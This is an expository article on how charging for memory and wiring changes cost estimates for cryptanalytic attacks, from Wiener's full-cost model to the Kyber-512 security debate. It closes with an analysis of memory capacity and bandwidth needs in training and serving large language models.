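The same comparison applies to hash collisions. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output, and a collision is two inputs that give the same output. If there are $n$ possible outputs, an attacker needs about $\sqrt{n}$ attempts to find a collision, with or without a large table. Keeping every output in a table has a full cost of $n^{2/3}$, while parallel collision search has a full cost of $n^{1/2}$.

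### Double encryption and a reversed ranking

In the discrete logarithm example, the two methods take the same number of steps but have different full costs. With double encryption, the method that takes more steps can have the lower full cost.

Double encryption means encrypting a message with one key and then encrypting the result with another. If a cipher has $n$ possible keys, there are $n^2$ pairs of keys, but an attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can avoid trying every pair by using a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker encrypts the message under every possible first key and stores the results in a table, then decrypts the encrypted form under every possible second key and looks for each result in the table. A match gives a candidate pair of keys. This takes about $n$ steps, hardly more than breaking single encryption, so many cryptographers thought double encryption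 had little value.

Amirazizi and Hellman's cost model supported that view. In their model, which treated wires as free, an attack on double encryption with $n$ processors cost no more than an exhaustive search for a single key. By Wiener's formula, a meet-in-the-middle attack has a full cost of $n^{4/3}$, because the processors constantly look up entries in a table of size $n$.

Parallel collision search needs less memory but more steps. Many pairs of chains meet by chance, but only one meeting reveals the keys, so the attacker has to find many meetings. With room for $w$ entries, this takes about $n^{3/2}/w^{1/2}$ steps. Wiener found that the full cost is lowest when both $w$ and the number of processors are about $n^{3/5}$. The number of steps and the full cost are then both $n^{6/5}$.

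The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the 1970s, has keys of 56 bits, so $n$ is $2^{56}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two attacks on double DES compare as follows:

| Attack on double DES | Steps | Table entries | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet-in-the-middle | 2⁵⁶ | 2⁵⁶ | 2⁷⁴·⁷ |
| Parallel collision search | 2⁶⁷·² | 2³³·⁶ | 2⁶⁷·² |

Parallel collision search takes about 2,400 times as many steps, but its full cost is about 180 times lower. Wiener concluded that double encryption offers some extra security against known attacks. It still offers far less than a single 112-bit key would, which is consistent with Amirazizi and Hellman's more general conclusion that multiple encryption is weaker than one key of the same total length.

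### Sharing one table among many targets

An attacker with many logarithms to find in the same group can build one table and use it for all of them. With Shanks' method, the best table size grows with the number of targets, because extra entries shorten every search. For $s$ logarithms, the best table has about $\sqrt{ns}$ entries, and each search takes about $\sqrt{n/s}$ multiplications. The full cost per logarithm falls as $n^{2/3}/s^{1/3}$.

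Parallel collision search can share work too, provided that the rule for moving from one element to the next doesn't depend on the target. Wiener used a rule that divides the group into about 20 parts and assigns each part a fixed multiplier whose logarithm the attacker already knows. Chains for different targets can then meet, and once the attacker knows one target's logarithm, a meeting reveals the other's. The full cost per logarithm falls as $\sqrt{n/s}$, faster than for Shanks' method. For the group of $2^{120}$ elements, the results are:

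| Logarithms sought | Full cost of each, Shanks' method | Full cost of each, parallel collision search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁰ |
| 2²⁰ | 2⁷³·³ | 2⁵⁰ |
| 2⁴⁰ | 2⁶⁶·⁷ | 2⁴⁰ |
| 2⁷² | 2⁵⁶ | 2²⁴ |

Parallel collision search reaches its lowest cost per logarithm, $n^{1/5}$, at $2^{72}$ targets. With more targets, the processors write to the shared memory so often that the cost of wiring outweighs the savings. The cost per logarithm for Shanks' method keeps falling until the table contains every element of the group and finding a logarithm is a single lookup. That lookup takes almost no operations, but its full cost is $n^{1/3}$, or $2^{40}$ in this example, because each request has to cross an enormous memory.

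Cipher keys can be attacked in bulk in a similar way, and the full cost changes the assessment of a well-known attack. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, showed how to find one of $N$ keys with $N^{2/3}$ operations and $N^{2/3}$ words of memory, after a precomputation of $N$ operations. He estimated that finding each DES key would cost between 1 and 100 dollars.

The attacker chooses a message and arranges for the target to encrypt it. To prepare the tables, the attacker encrypts the same message under a random key, turns the result into another key, and repeats this many times to produce a chain of keys, storing only the first and last. When the target's encrypted message arrives, the attacker turns it into a key and repeats the same steps from there until reaching a stored last key. Recalculating the chain that ends in that key usually reveals the target's key.

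In Hellman's version, the chains are $n^{1/3}$ keys long. Wiener pointed out that the search for one key can't use more than about $n^{1/3}$ processors, so it takes about $n^{1/3}$ units of time. The attacker needs $n^{2/3}$ units of memory throughout, so the full cost is $n$. Finding one key therefore has no lower a full cost than trying every key, even if somebody else has already done the precomputation.

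The method does become worthwhile when an attacker wants many keys. With a suitable chain length, it can recover about $n^{1/4}$ keys, or around 16,000 for DES, for a full cost on the order of one exhaustive search. Wiener's modified version raises this to $n^{3/5}$, or about 13 billion. It ends each chain at a distinguished key, so the processors access memory less often, and it builds the tables one after another in the same memory. This does not refute Hellman's price estimate, since Wiener noted that a constant-factor advantage over exhaustive search may remain if memory is much cheaper than processors.

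Wiring makes the biggest difference when an attacker wants all $n$ keys at once. Amirazizi and Hellman calculated that looking up each key in a complete table would cost about one unit. Wiener, who included wiring, calculated a cost of $n^{1/3}$ per key, which is about 400,000 units for DES.

The table below lists Wiener's main results, except those for factoring. For each column he used the version of an attack with the lowest cost by that measure, which is why parallel collision search appears with only $n$ steps for double encryption.

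| Problem | Method | Steps | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discrete logarithm | Shanks | n^(1/2) | n^(2/3) |
| | Parallel collision search | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| Each of many discrete logarithms | Shanks | about 1 | n^(1/3) |
| | Parallel collision search | about 1 | n^(1/5) |
| One cipher key | All methods | n | n |
| Each of many cipher keys | Table lookup | about 1 | n^(1/3) |
| Double encryption | Meet-in-the-middle | n | n^(4/3) |
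| | Parallel collision search | n | n^(6/5) |
| Triple encryption with two keys | Unlimited chosen messages | n | n^(4/3) |
| | w known messages out of u possible | nu/w | nu/w^(2/3) |
| Triple encryption with three keys | Meet-in-the-middle | n² | n^(7/3) |
| | Parallel collision search | n² | n^(11/5) |
| Hash collision | Table of outputs | n^(1/2) | n^(2/3) |
| | Parallel collision search | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) |

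The full cost of attacking triple encryption with three keys is $n$ times that of attacking double encryption, because the attacker can try each possible first key and attack the remaining two as double encryption. Two-key triple encryption uses the same key for the first and last operations. The best attack on it takes only $n$ steps, but the target has to encrypt about $n$ messages of the attacker's choice, which is rarely practical.

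### Flat chips and thin wires

Wiener answered two objections to his treatment of wiring. One was that he had underestimated how much wiring a machine needs. Engineers lay out circuits on flat pieces of silicon, so a cube full of processors and wires may be unrealistic. In a machine of fixed thickness, the wiring grows as $(pr)^2$ instead of $(pr)^{3/2}$. Wiener accepted this for a single chip but replied that an attack of practical interest needs many circuit boards. Boards stacked in racks form a three-dimensional machine, and a cable between the first and last boards doesn't have to run the full length of every board between them.

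Jaques considers a flat machine more realistic even at very large sizes, because heat can escape only through the surface. As a machine grows in all three dimensions, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so it eventually can't get rid of its heat. In a flat machine, the cube root in $T\,r\,m^{1/3}$ becomes a square root. That would raise the full cost of Shanks' method in the earlier example from $2^{80}$ to $2^{90}$ and leave the rho method at $2^{60}$. Wiener's choice of three dimensions therefore favours methods that need a lot of memory.

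The other objection was that wires are thin and cheap, so nobody will ever build a machine in which the wires force the other parts further apart. Wiener replied that fast connections need more than wire. A signal takes significant time to travel even a metre, so a long connection needs components along the way to hold requests in transit. These take up space and add to the cost, especially when there are thousands of processors and memory blocks.

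He also considered wires that take up no space but still cost something per unit of length. The wiring for $n$ processors and $n$ memory blocks would then grow as $n^{4/3}$ instead of $n^{3/2}$. The formula $T\,r\,m^{1/3}$ would stay the same, because a wire across a large memory has the same length however thin it is. The full costs in his table would not change either, because wiring never costs more than both the processors and the memory in the best designs. The objection therefore affects only machines with far more wiring than an attacker would choose.

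### What the constants can change

All these results describe how costs grow with problem size, and they leave out constant factors that can be very large. Wiener warned against treating the rule that the number of processors should grow as $m^{2/3}$ as an actual processor count. For a memory of $m = 10^9$ bytes, that would give a million processors, but a detailed analysis of a particular attack might show that the best number is $(m/10^9)^{2/3}$, which is a single processor.

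Amirazizi and Hellman's prices show how much this can matter. Suppose a processor costs a million times as much as a unit of memory, and a unit of wiring costs the same as a unit of memory. With these prices, Wiener's formula makes Shanks' method only about three times as expensive as the rho method for the group of $2^{120}$ elements, instead of a million times. The attacker would need about a trillion processors, and the table and wiring together would cost only about twice as much as the processors. For a group of $2^{180}$ elements, the ratio rises to about 2,000.

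Amirazizi and Hellman also expected the price gap to be much smaller for special-purpose chips, perhaps a factor of 10 to 100. At a factor of 100, Shanks' method would be about 20,000 times as expensive as the rho method for the group of $2^{120}$ elements. Wiener's formula correctly predicts which method is cheaper for large enough problems, but how much cheaper it is for a given problem depends on the prices of processors, memory and wiring.

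An analyst studying a real target therefore has to include prices again. Longa, Wang and Szefer did this in *The Cost to Break SIKE* for SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They designed specialised chips for the slowest calculations in parallel collision search and based their estimate of the attack on a budget that had to cover both computing and memory.

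## Whether large memory should be charged: factoring and lattice attacks

Designing and pricing special chips, as Longa and colleagues did, takes a lot of work, so most cryptanalysts use a simple rule for the cost of memory. Three rules are common, and cryptanalysts can reach different conclusions about whether an encryption scheme is safe depending on which one they use.

The random-access machine (RAM) model is the rule most favorable to the attacker. It counts reading an entry as one step, however large the memory is. A second rule accounts for the distance across the memory, so the number of steps per access grows with the square root of the memory's size in a flat machine, or the cube root in a three-dimensional one. *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2022), cites an estimate, based on energy figures from Intel, that reading one bit out of $N$ is equivalent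 to $\sqrt{N}/32$ operations on single bits. This is about 2,800 operations for a memory of one gigabyte, and 34 billion for a memory of $2^{80}$ bits.

The third rule is area-time cost, the chip area a machine occupies multiplied by its running time. Suppose $N$ processors each send one request to a flat memory of $N$ units. The requests take about $\sqrt{N}$ ticks to arrive, so the area-time cost per request is about $\sqrt{N}$, the same as under the second rule. The two rules differ when a few processors use a very large memory, because area-time cost, like full cost, includes idle memory.

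### The same attack under two rules

*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) uses an attack on AES-128 to show how much the choice of rule can matter. The attacker only wants to distinguish the cipher's output from random data. The attacker appends a long fixed string to two blocks of output, hashes the result and looks at one bit of the hash. For almost any string, that bit is very slightly biased, and a few strings give a larger bias. To succeed with probability $2^{n-64}$, the attacker needs a string of about $2^{2n}$ bits.

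In the RAM model, the cost grows with the string's length, as $2^{2n}$. Area-time cost grows as $2^{3n}$ because the string occupies an area of $2^{2n}$, which signals take about $2^n$ time to cross.

The obvious alternative is to try keys at random, which takes $2^{n+64}$ attempts for the same chance of success and needs almost no memory. For $n = 40$, ignoring constant factors, that is $2^{104}$ in both the RAM model and area-time. The hash attack takes $2^{80}$ operations in the RAM model, so trying keys takes about 16 million times as many. Measured by area-time, the hash attack takes $2^{120}$, about 65,000 times as much as trying keys.

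Nobody could carry out the hash attack, because finding a good string would take an inconceivable amount of computation. Standard definitions of security count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find the string. Bernstein and Lange recommended switching to area-time cost and also requiring that an attacker be able to find the attack. Area-time cost alone wouldn't be enough, because the hash attack still has a lower area-time cost than trying keys when $n$ is below 32.

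The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards, checked these rules against market prices. It estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes $2^{143}$ logic-gate operations. On bitcoin-mining hardware, that would cost about $2^{64}$ dollars, mostly for energy. Solar panels covering the Earth would need about 500 years to collect that much energy.

NIST calculated that, for the same money, an attacker could maintain between $2^{95}$ and $2^{100}$ bits of memory for 500 years, or pay for random access to between $2^{105}$ and $2^{120}$ bits. Under the area-time model, the attacker could make only $2^{95}$ accesses to a memory of $2^{95}$ bits. NIST concluded that for attacks of this size that depend heavily on memory, the RAM model almost always underestimates the cost and the area-time model almost always overestimates it. A three-dimensional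 version of the area-time model could err in either direction.

### Factoring

RSA encryption is secure only if a large number $N$ is hard to factor into primes. The best known method for factoring large numbers, the number field sieve, has two main stages. In the first, the attacker collects many relations, which are pairs of products of small primes that leave the same remainder when divided by $N$. In the second, called the matrix step, the attacker looks for a set of relations whose product is a square on both sides. This gives two numbers $x$ and $y$ whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by $N$, and the greatest common divisor of $x - y$ and $N$ is often a factor of $N$.

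Finding the right set means solving a huge system of linear equations. If the matrix has $m$ rows, the attacker multiplies it by a vector about $m$ times, and each multiplication takes about $m$ steps because most entries are zero. The attacker must hold the whole matrix in memory throughout. One processor therefore takes $m^2$ steps and uses $m$ units of memory, so the full cost is $m^3$.

Researchers write the cost of factoring $N$ as

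$$L(c) = e^{\,c\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

and compare methods by the constant $c$. Counting steps alone gives $L(1.90188)$. With one processor and a memory large enough for the matrix, the full cost is about $L(2.852)$.

Bernstein (2001), in *Circuits for Integer Factorization*, proposed spreading the matrix over a flat grid of small processors that pass data to their neighbours. Each multiplication then takes only about $\sqrt{m}$ units of time, so the matrix step has an area-time cost of $m^{2.5}$. He also used a smaller matrix, which requires more work to collect relations. These changes reduced the total area-time cost to $L(1.976)$. He argued that an attacker with a large enough budget could factor numbers with three times as many digits for the same cost.

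Wiener's three-dimensional design lowers the cost further, to $m^{7/3}$ for the matrix step and, at best, $L(1.94961)$ overall. For a 1024-bit number, this overall cost is less than five times the step count, ignoring lower-order terms. Charging for memory therefore hardly changes the cost of factoring if the attacker designs the machine to account for that charge.

Lenstra, Shamir and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of Bernstein's Factorization Circuit*, agreed with Bernstein's cost for the circuit but not with his comparison to previously known methods. They argued that the circuit would let an attacker factor numbers with only 1.17 times as many digits as those methods could, and only under a measure of cost they considered non-standard.

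They also found that the matrix step matters little at practical sizes. With a better way of routing data across the grid, and an optimistic assumption about the matrix's size, a device costing a few thousand dollars could complete the matrix step for a 1024-bit number within a day. In their view, the practical security of RSA depended entirely on the difficulty of collecting relations.

### Kyber-512 and the cost of sieving

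Memory had a much larger effect on the estimates for lattice attacks, and a new standard depended on those estimates. Kyber lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and is meant to resist quantum computers. NIST selected it in 2022 and standardised it in 2024 as ML-KEM. The smallest version, Kyber-512, was supposed to be at least as hard to break as AES-128.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The best known attacks on Kyber need to find very short vectors, or steps between grid points, in a lattice of several hundred dimensions. They do this by sieving, in which the attacker fills memory with a list of random lattice vectors and looks for pairs that point in similar directions. Subtracting one vector in a pair from the other gives a shorter vector, which goes into a new list. The attacker repeats this with each new list until the vectors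 are short enough.

In $d$ dimensions, each list needs about $2^{0.2075d}$ vectors. Comparing every pair would take $2^{0.415d}$ steps, so attackers sort the vectors into buckets by direction and compare only those in the same bucket. In the RAM model, this reduces the number of steps to $2^{0.2925d}$.

Moody (2022), in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, announced that NIST planned to include Kyber-512 in the standard, although it might fall slightly short of AES-128 by gate count. His colleague Ray Perlner explained the reasoning a week later. The best published attack on Kyber-512 took $2^{137}$ operations, six bits fewer than breaking AES-128, where each bit doubles the work. This figure did not count the work of accessing an enormous memory. From the documents of two competing schemes, NTRU and NTRU Prime, Perlner inferred that memory access would add 20 to 40 bits, more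 than the six Kyber-512 needed to match AES-128.

Bernstein, a co-author of NTRU Prime, had opposed the RAM model for years. In *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, he recalled describing constant-time access to massive storage as "craziness". But he thought NIST had added the cost of memory incorrectly. In a blog post, Bernstein (2023) gave a made-up example of an attack with $2^{95}$ iterations. Each iteration takes $2^{25}$ operations of computing and a memory access that costs as much as $2^{35}$ operations. The correct total is

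$$2^{95} \times (2^{25} + 2^{35}) \approx 2^{130}$$

Multiplying the two costs within each iteration instead gives $2^{155}$, which wrongly puts the total well above the $2^{143}$ for AES-128 rather than well below it.

Bernstein (2023), in *Re: Kyber security level?*, then considered the attacks on Kyber-512 known in 2020. Kyber's designers had estimated that these take about $2^{118}$ iterations and $2^{151}$ bit operations. He estimated that memory access is equivalent to $2^{154}$ bit operations, so the total for computation and memory access is also about $2^{154}$. Adding NIST's 40 bits to the exponent of 151 would instead give $2^{191}$.

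Perlner replied that the figures of 151 and 154 weren't comparable, because only the first included several corrections to the simple estimate of $2^{118}$. He said 154 should be compared with 118, a gap of 36 bits. He added that NIST did not claim a security level of $2^{191}$.

The disagreement depends on what makes up the 33 bits between 118 and 151. The cost of memory access stays at $2^{154}$ if they are all computation within an iteration, but rises to $2^{187}$ if they are all extra iterations, because each of those also needs memory access. Perlner listed several corrections that clearly add iterations, and Bernstein agreed that it made sense to multiply those by the cost of memory access. But Perlner acknowledged that NIST hadn't done the full calculation, so its figure of 40 bits had little support.

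NIST later published lower figures in its FAQ, which Zhao, Ding and Yang quote in *Sieving with Streamed Memory Access*. NIST estimated that the attack would take about $2^{147}$ gates, or $2^{160}$ operations with memory included. By these estimates, Kyber-512 was still harder to break than AES-128, but including memory added only 13 bits.

### Redesigning the sieve

Adding a charge for memory to an attack designed for free memory overestimates the cost, because an attacker charged for memory would use a different design. Jaques calculated how much difference this makes for sieving. The table gives the exponent in each case, so 0.2925 means a cost of $2^{0.2925d}$.

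| Treatment of memory | Flat machine | Three-dimensional machine |
|---|---|---|
| Access is free | 0.2925 | 0.2925 |
| Every operation includes a trip across the memory | 0.396 | 0.362 |
| Larger buckets, so that each trip serves more comparisons | 0.3495 | 0.3294 |
| Buckets within buckets | 0.3113 | 0.2925 |

In the last design, the machine sorts the vectors into large buckets and stores each bucket's vectors close together. It then sorts each bucket into smaller ones, so data travel far mainly in the first sort. Sorting $M$ vectors takes about $M^{3/2}$ work on a flat machine and $M^{4/3}$ on a three-dimensional one. With $M = 2^{0.2075d}$, these are $2^{0.3113d}$ and $2^{0.2767d}$. In three dimensions, sorting therefore takes less work than the $2^{0.2925d}$ operations of the sieve itself, and memory adds nothing to the exponent.

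At 400 dimensions, roughly the size relevant to Kyber-512, the redesign saves 34 bits on a flat machine compared with counting a trip across the memory for every operation. Jaques considered flat machines the realistic case, so he concluded that memory still matters in practice. He estimated that it adds 10 to 31 bits at the sizes cryptographers use, and that breaking Kyber-512 would take about $2^{155}$ operations. That estimate includes a constant for the work of sorting, which he described as fairly arbitrary. Setting the constant to one raised his results by 16 to 29 bits.

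The arrangement of the machine matters too. In a discussion that Bernstein (2023) started, *Structure of memory access in sieving*, John Schanck estimated the data movement in one part of an attack on Kyber-512. He kept total memory at $2^{97}$ bits and divided it among different numbers of processors. The last column, which is not Schanck's, multiplies total memory by the number of operations each processor performs, to show how long the machine ties up its memory.

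| Processors | Memory per processor, bits | Operations | Memory × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁹⁷ | 2¹³³ | 2²³⁰ |
| 2¹⁷ | 2⁸⁰ | 2¹³⁷ | 2²¹⁷ |
| 2³⁷ | 2⁶⁰ | 2¹⁴² | 2²⁰² |
| 2⁵⁷ | 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2¹⁸⁸ |
| 2⁷⁷ | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁵³ | 2¹⁷³ |
| 2⁹⁷ | 1 | 2¹⁵⁹ | 2¹⁵⁹ |

The machine with the fewest operations occupies its memory the longest, so the two measures rank the six machines in opposite orders. Schanck warned that his figures leave out computation, and that a different sieve would probably do better in the last two or three cases. He also said that nothing in his work suggested Kyber-512 was weaker than AES-128.

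Zhao, Ding and Yang have since built a sieve that mostly reads its main memory in order instead of jumping around in it. Their paper, *Sieving with Streaming Memory Access* (2025), reports that the sieve's buckets shrink so quickly from one round of sorting to the next that they soon fit into smaller, faster memories. The program solved a 183-dimensional test problem in 30 days on a server with 112 processor cores and 0.87 terabytes of memory. After an early version of the paper appeared, Bernstein (2024) wrote that the new method made memory-access costs "practically disappear". That extrapolates far beyond the experiment, because a 400-dimensional sieve needs about $2^{45}$ times as many vectors, far too many for the fast memories in any one server.

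Despite the dispute, CRYPTREC (2026), the Japanese government's programme for evaluating cryptography, judged that all versions of the ML-KEM standard have adequate security margins against known attacks.

### Which error is safe

Ignoring the cost of memory leads to longer keys, which Wiener defended as a precaution. For Kyber, longer keys add little overhead. Moving from Kyber-512 to Kyber-768, which Moody recommended as the default, increases the public key from 800 to 1,184 bytes and the encrypted reply from 768 to 1,088. John Mattsson of Ericsson objected that network packets hold only about 1,300 bytes, so the larger version leaves less room for other data and can slow connections. But relying on the cost of memory for protection could have much worse consequences, because if someone finds a sieve that needs less memory, attackers may be able to decrypt messages they recorded years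 earlier.

Memory may also become cheaper relative to computing. Longa and colleagues estimated that a small version of SIKE would take 128 times as long to break as AES-128 with 2020 technology, but only 16 times as long with 2040 technology. Perlner extended the trend to 2120 in a rough calculation and found that SIKE would then be easier to break, taking one year compared with about 250 for AES-128. Longa replied that a forecast for 2120 was irrelevant to their strength today. In 2022, Castryck and Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core using an entirely different attack, so the cost of memory had not protected it.

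Ignoring memory is less safe when comparing two encryption schemes. If the best attack on one needs an enormous memory and the best attack on the other needs almost none, ignoring memory makes only the first scheme look weaker than it is, an objection Longa raised in defense of SIKE. A designer could then reject the scheme that would cost more to break.

Ignoring memory is a dangerous error when forecasting what an attacker can build, because it makes impossible machines look affordable. Of Schanck's six machines, the single processor with $2^{97}$ bits of memory needs the fewest operations. By NIST's estimates, just maintaining that much memory for 500 years would cost roughly the whole budget of $2^{64}$ dollars. If the memory were spread around the globe, a processor that waited for each reply could make only about $2^{38}$ accesses in that time.

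## Memory: how much must be held and how fast it must be read

Training a language model takes far less memory than running a sieve for Kyber-512. Training Llama 3.1 405B requires keeping about 6.5 terabytes from one calculation to the next, which would fit in the high-bandwidth memory of 81 H100s. That memory must also supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. The speed required depends on how many operations they perform for each byte they receive, which can be more than a thousand in training but is about one when the model answers a single user.

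### What a training run keeps in memory

A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, but training takes eight times as much memory. Most of the increase comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Meta used a variant of Adam, the usual choice. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). The chips also keep a 32-bit copy of each parameter, because the changes are often too small to register in a 16-bit number. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the byte counts, and the last column applies them to Llama.

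| Item | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Momentum | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Variance | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Total | 16 | 6.48 TB |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count, although the total depends on the training recipe. Meta summed gradients in 32-bit precision, which would bring the total to 18 bytes per parameter, or 7.3 terabytes.

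The chips also have to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass has used them. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for their size. For $b$ passages of $s$ tokens, in a model that represents each token by $h$ numbers, one layer needs

$$sbh\left(34 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right) \text{ bytes}$$

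Here $a$ is the number of attention heads, which are separate sets of comparisons between tokens. The 34 covers the lists of numbers that enter the layer's matrices and other steps. The other term covers the comparisons between every pair of tokens, and the memory for these grows with the square of the passage length. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens, this term equals 80, and the comparisons take up 70 per cent of the activation memory. With passages of 8,192 tokens, the term would be 320.

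The chips can recalculate the comparisons instead of storing them. The activations for one passage of 8,192 tokens then take about 4.6 gigabytes per layer in Llama, or 575 gigabytes for all 126 layers, ignoring small differences between GPT-3's layers and Llama's. Each training step covers about 2,000 such passages. Storing the activations for all of them at once would take 1.2 petabytes, so the chips work through the passages in turn.

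### Why the cluster has 200 times the memory

Meta's 16,384 H100s had 1.3 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, about 200 times what the 16-byte count requires. This is mainly because Meta needed thousands of chips to finish pre-training in months, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory in the same package as the processor. 81 chips would have held enough memory, but at 400 trillion useful operations per second each, they would have taken 37 years.

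The run did use much of the extra memory. Each of the 128 copies of the model needed its own 16-bit parameters, which took 104 terabytes in total, or 6.3 gigabytes per chip. Activations probably took much more. The first server in each copy starts on another passage as soon as it sends its results to the next server, so it has to keep activations for every passage that later servers are still processing. Dividing the layers among more servers therefore doesn't reduce the activation memory on the first one, as Korthikanti and colleagues showed.

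By their formula, the first server in each Llama copy would need about 72 gigabytes per chip for activations. Together with the parameters, that nearly fills each chip's 80 gigabytes. This rough estimate suggests why Meta took care to free intermediate results early. Servers later in the sequence hold fewer passages, so they have more room.

Some memory also goes to waste. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training run out of memory while over 30 per cent was still free, because the free space was split into pieces too small to use.

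Full cost includes all the memory a run ties up, whether or not it is in use. Running 81 chips for 37 years ties up about the same number of gigabyte-hours as running 16,384 chips for 67 days, provided the chips are equally productive. Neither Wiener nor Meta made this calculation. If memory and processors come in fixed proportions, chip-hours already measure how much on-chip memory a run ties up and for how long.

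A mixture-of-experts model needs more memory relative to its computation. According to *FengHuang* (2025), models have needed more and more memory while the operations per generated token have stayed level or fallen, and DeepSeek-V3 leaves up to 95 per cent of its parameters inactive for a given token. At that ratio, a model with 405 billion active parameters would have 8.1 trillion in total. At 16 bytes each, they would take 130 terabytes, the memory of 1,620 H100s, or a tenth of Meta's cluster. But 128 copies of the 16-bit parameters alone would take 2.1 petabytes, more than the cluster has, so the developer would have to spread each copy over more chips.

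### How many operations each byte has to support

Suppose a computation performs $F$ operations and moves $B$ bytes between the processor and its memory. If the processor can perform $P$ operations a second and the memory can deliver $W$ bytes a second, the arithmetic takes at least $F/P$ seconds and the transfers take at least $B/W$. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the computation can't finish before the slower one does. The rate it can reach is therefore

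$$\text{rate} \le \min\left(P,\; W \times \frac{F}{B}\right)$$

Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed this roofline model in *Roofline* as a visual guide to performance. On a graph, the performance limit rises with the arithmetic intensity, $F/B$, until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic rate, then stays flat. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its limit flattens at about 295 operations per byte. Below that, the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

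To see where training falls, take a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns and apply it to $T$ tokens at once. This takes $2abT$ operations. If every 16-bit number moves only once, the chip moves $2(ab + aT + bT)$ bytes, so the intensity $I$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{I} = \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{T}$$

The smallest of the three dimensions largely determines the intensity. For a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 and a passage of 8,192 tokens, the intensity is 4,096 operations per byte. Meta split its matrices across eight chips, which reduces the intensity to about 1,500, still five times what an H100 needs. Splitting them across 64 chips would reduce it to about 245, and memory speed would start to limit the chips.

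Training includes some steps that are not large matrix products, such as rescaling a list of numbers. In *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training*, Kundu, Guo and colleagues classify such steps as generally limited by memory, because they involve little arithmetic per byte. Programmers can merge several of these steps so that the data stay on the processor between them. The memory-limited work that remains is one reason chips fall well short of their peak rate even in training.

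### Generating one token at a time

When a model writes an answer for one user, each new token depends on the one before, so the chips can process only one token at a time and $T$ is 1. They fetch each two-byte parameter from memory and use it for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity falls to about 1. At that intensity, an H100 can do at most 3.35 trillion operations a second, a third of one per cent of its peak.

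For Llama 3.1 405B spread over 16 H100s, reading the parameters takes at least 15 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed, so faster arithmetic units would make almost no difference.

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI and Memory Wall* by running two older models of nearly the same size and operation count on an ordinary Intel server processor. BERT-Base processes a whole passage at once, while GPT-2 generates text token by token. GPT-2 took much longer at every passage length they tried because it had to move far more data for about the same amount of arithmetic.

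Processing a user's prompt is more like training than generating the answer is, because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) describe prompt processing as often limited by arithmetic and the generation that follows as limited by memory. A thousand tokens of prompt and a thousand tokens of answer take about the same number of operations, but for a single user the answer can occupy the chips nearly 300 times as long. An operation count is therefore a poor guide to the hardware needed to answer queries.

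Serving many users together reduces the memory reads needed per token, because the chips can read each parameter once and apply it to everyone's next token. If the matrices are split across eight H100s, the formula above implies that arithmetic would become the limit at about 350 users. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a twentieth of its parameters per token would need about 7,000 users to reach that point, because each parameter applies to only a twentieth of them.

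Each user also needs a separate key-value cache, which stores results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. The chips have to read this cache for every new token, and sharing the parameters among more users doesn't reduce that reading. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, so long documents and models that write out lengthy reasoning both increase how much the chips must store and read.

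The same limit applies to the generation stage of reinforcement learning, which accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every answer. If the chips reached 40 per cent of peak while training but only 10 per cent while generating, generation would take more than half the time.

### How far matrix multiplication can reuse data

The intensities above hold only if each number moves between main memory and the processor once. Large matrices don't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so the chip has to read many numbers more than once. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, each followed by an addition. If the chip fetched both inputs from main memory for every multiplication, it would read $2n^3$ numbers.

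It can do much better by working in blocks. Suppose the fast memory has room for $M$ numbers. The chip uses nearly all of it for a square block of the result, about $\sqrt{M}$ on each side. It then reads $\sqrt{M}$ numbers from a column of the first matrix and $\sqrt{M}$ from a row of the second. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other contributes to all $M$ entries in the block. The chip therefore gets $M$ multiplications from $2\sqrt{M}$ reads, and the whole product takes about

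$$\frac{2n^3}{\sqrt{M}}$$

reads. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, proved that the standard method can't beat $n^3/\sqrt{M}$ by more than a constant factor. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, showed that the constant is 2, so for large matrices working in blocks is as good as possible.

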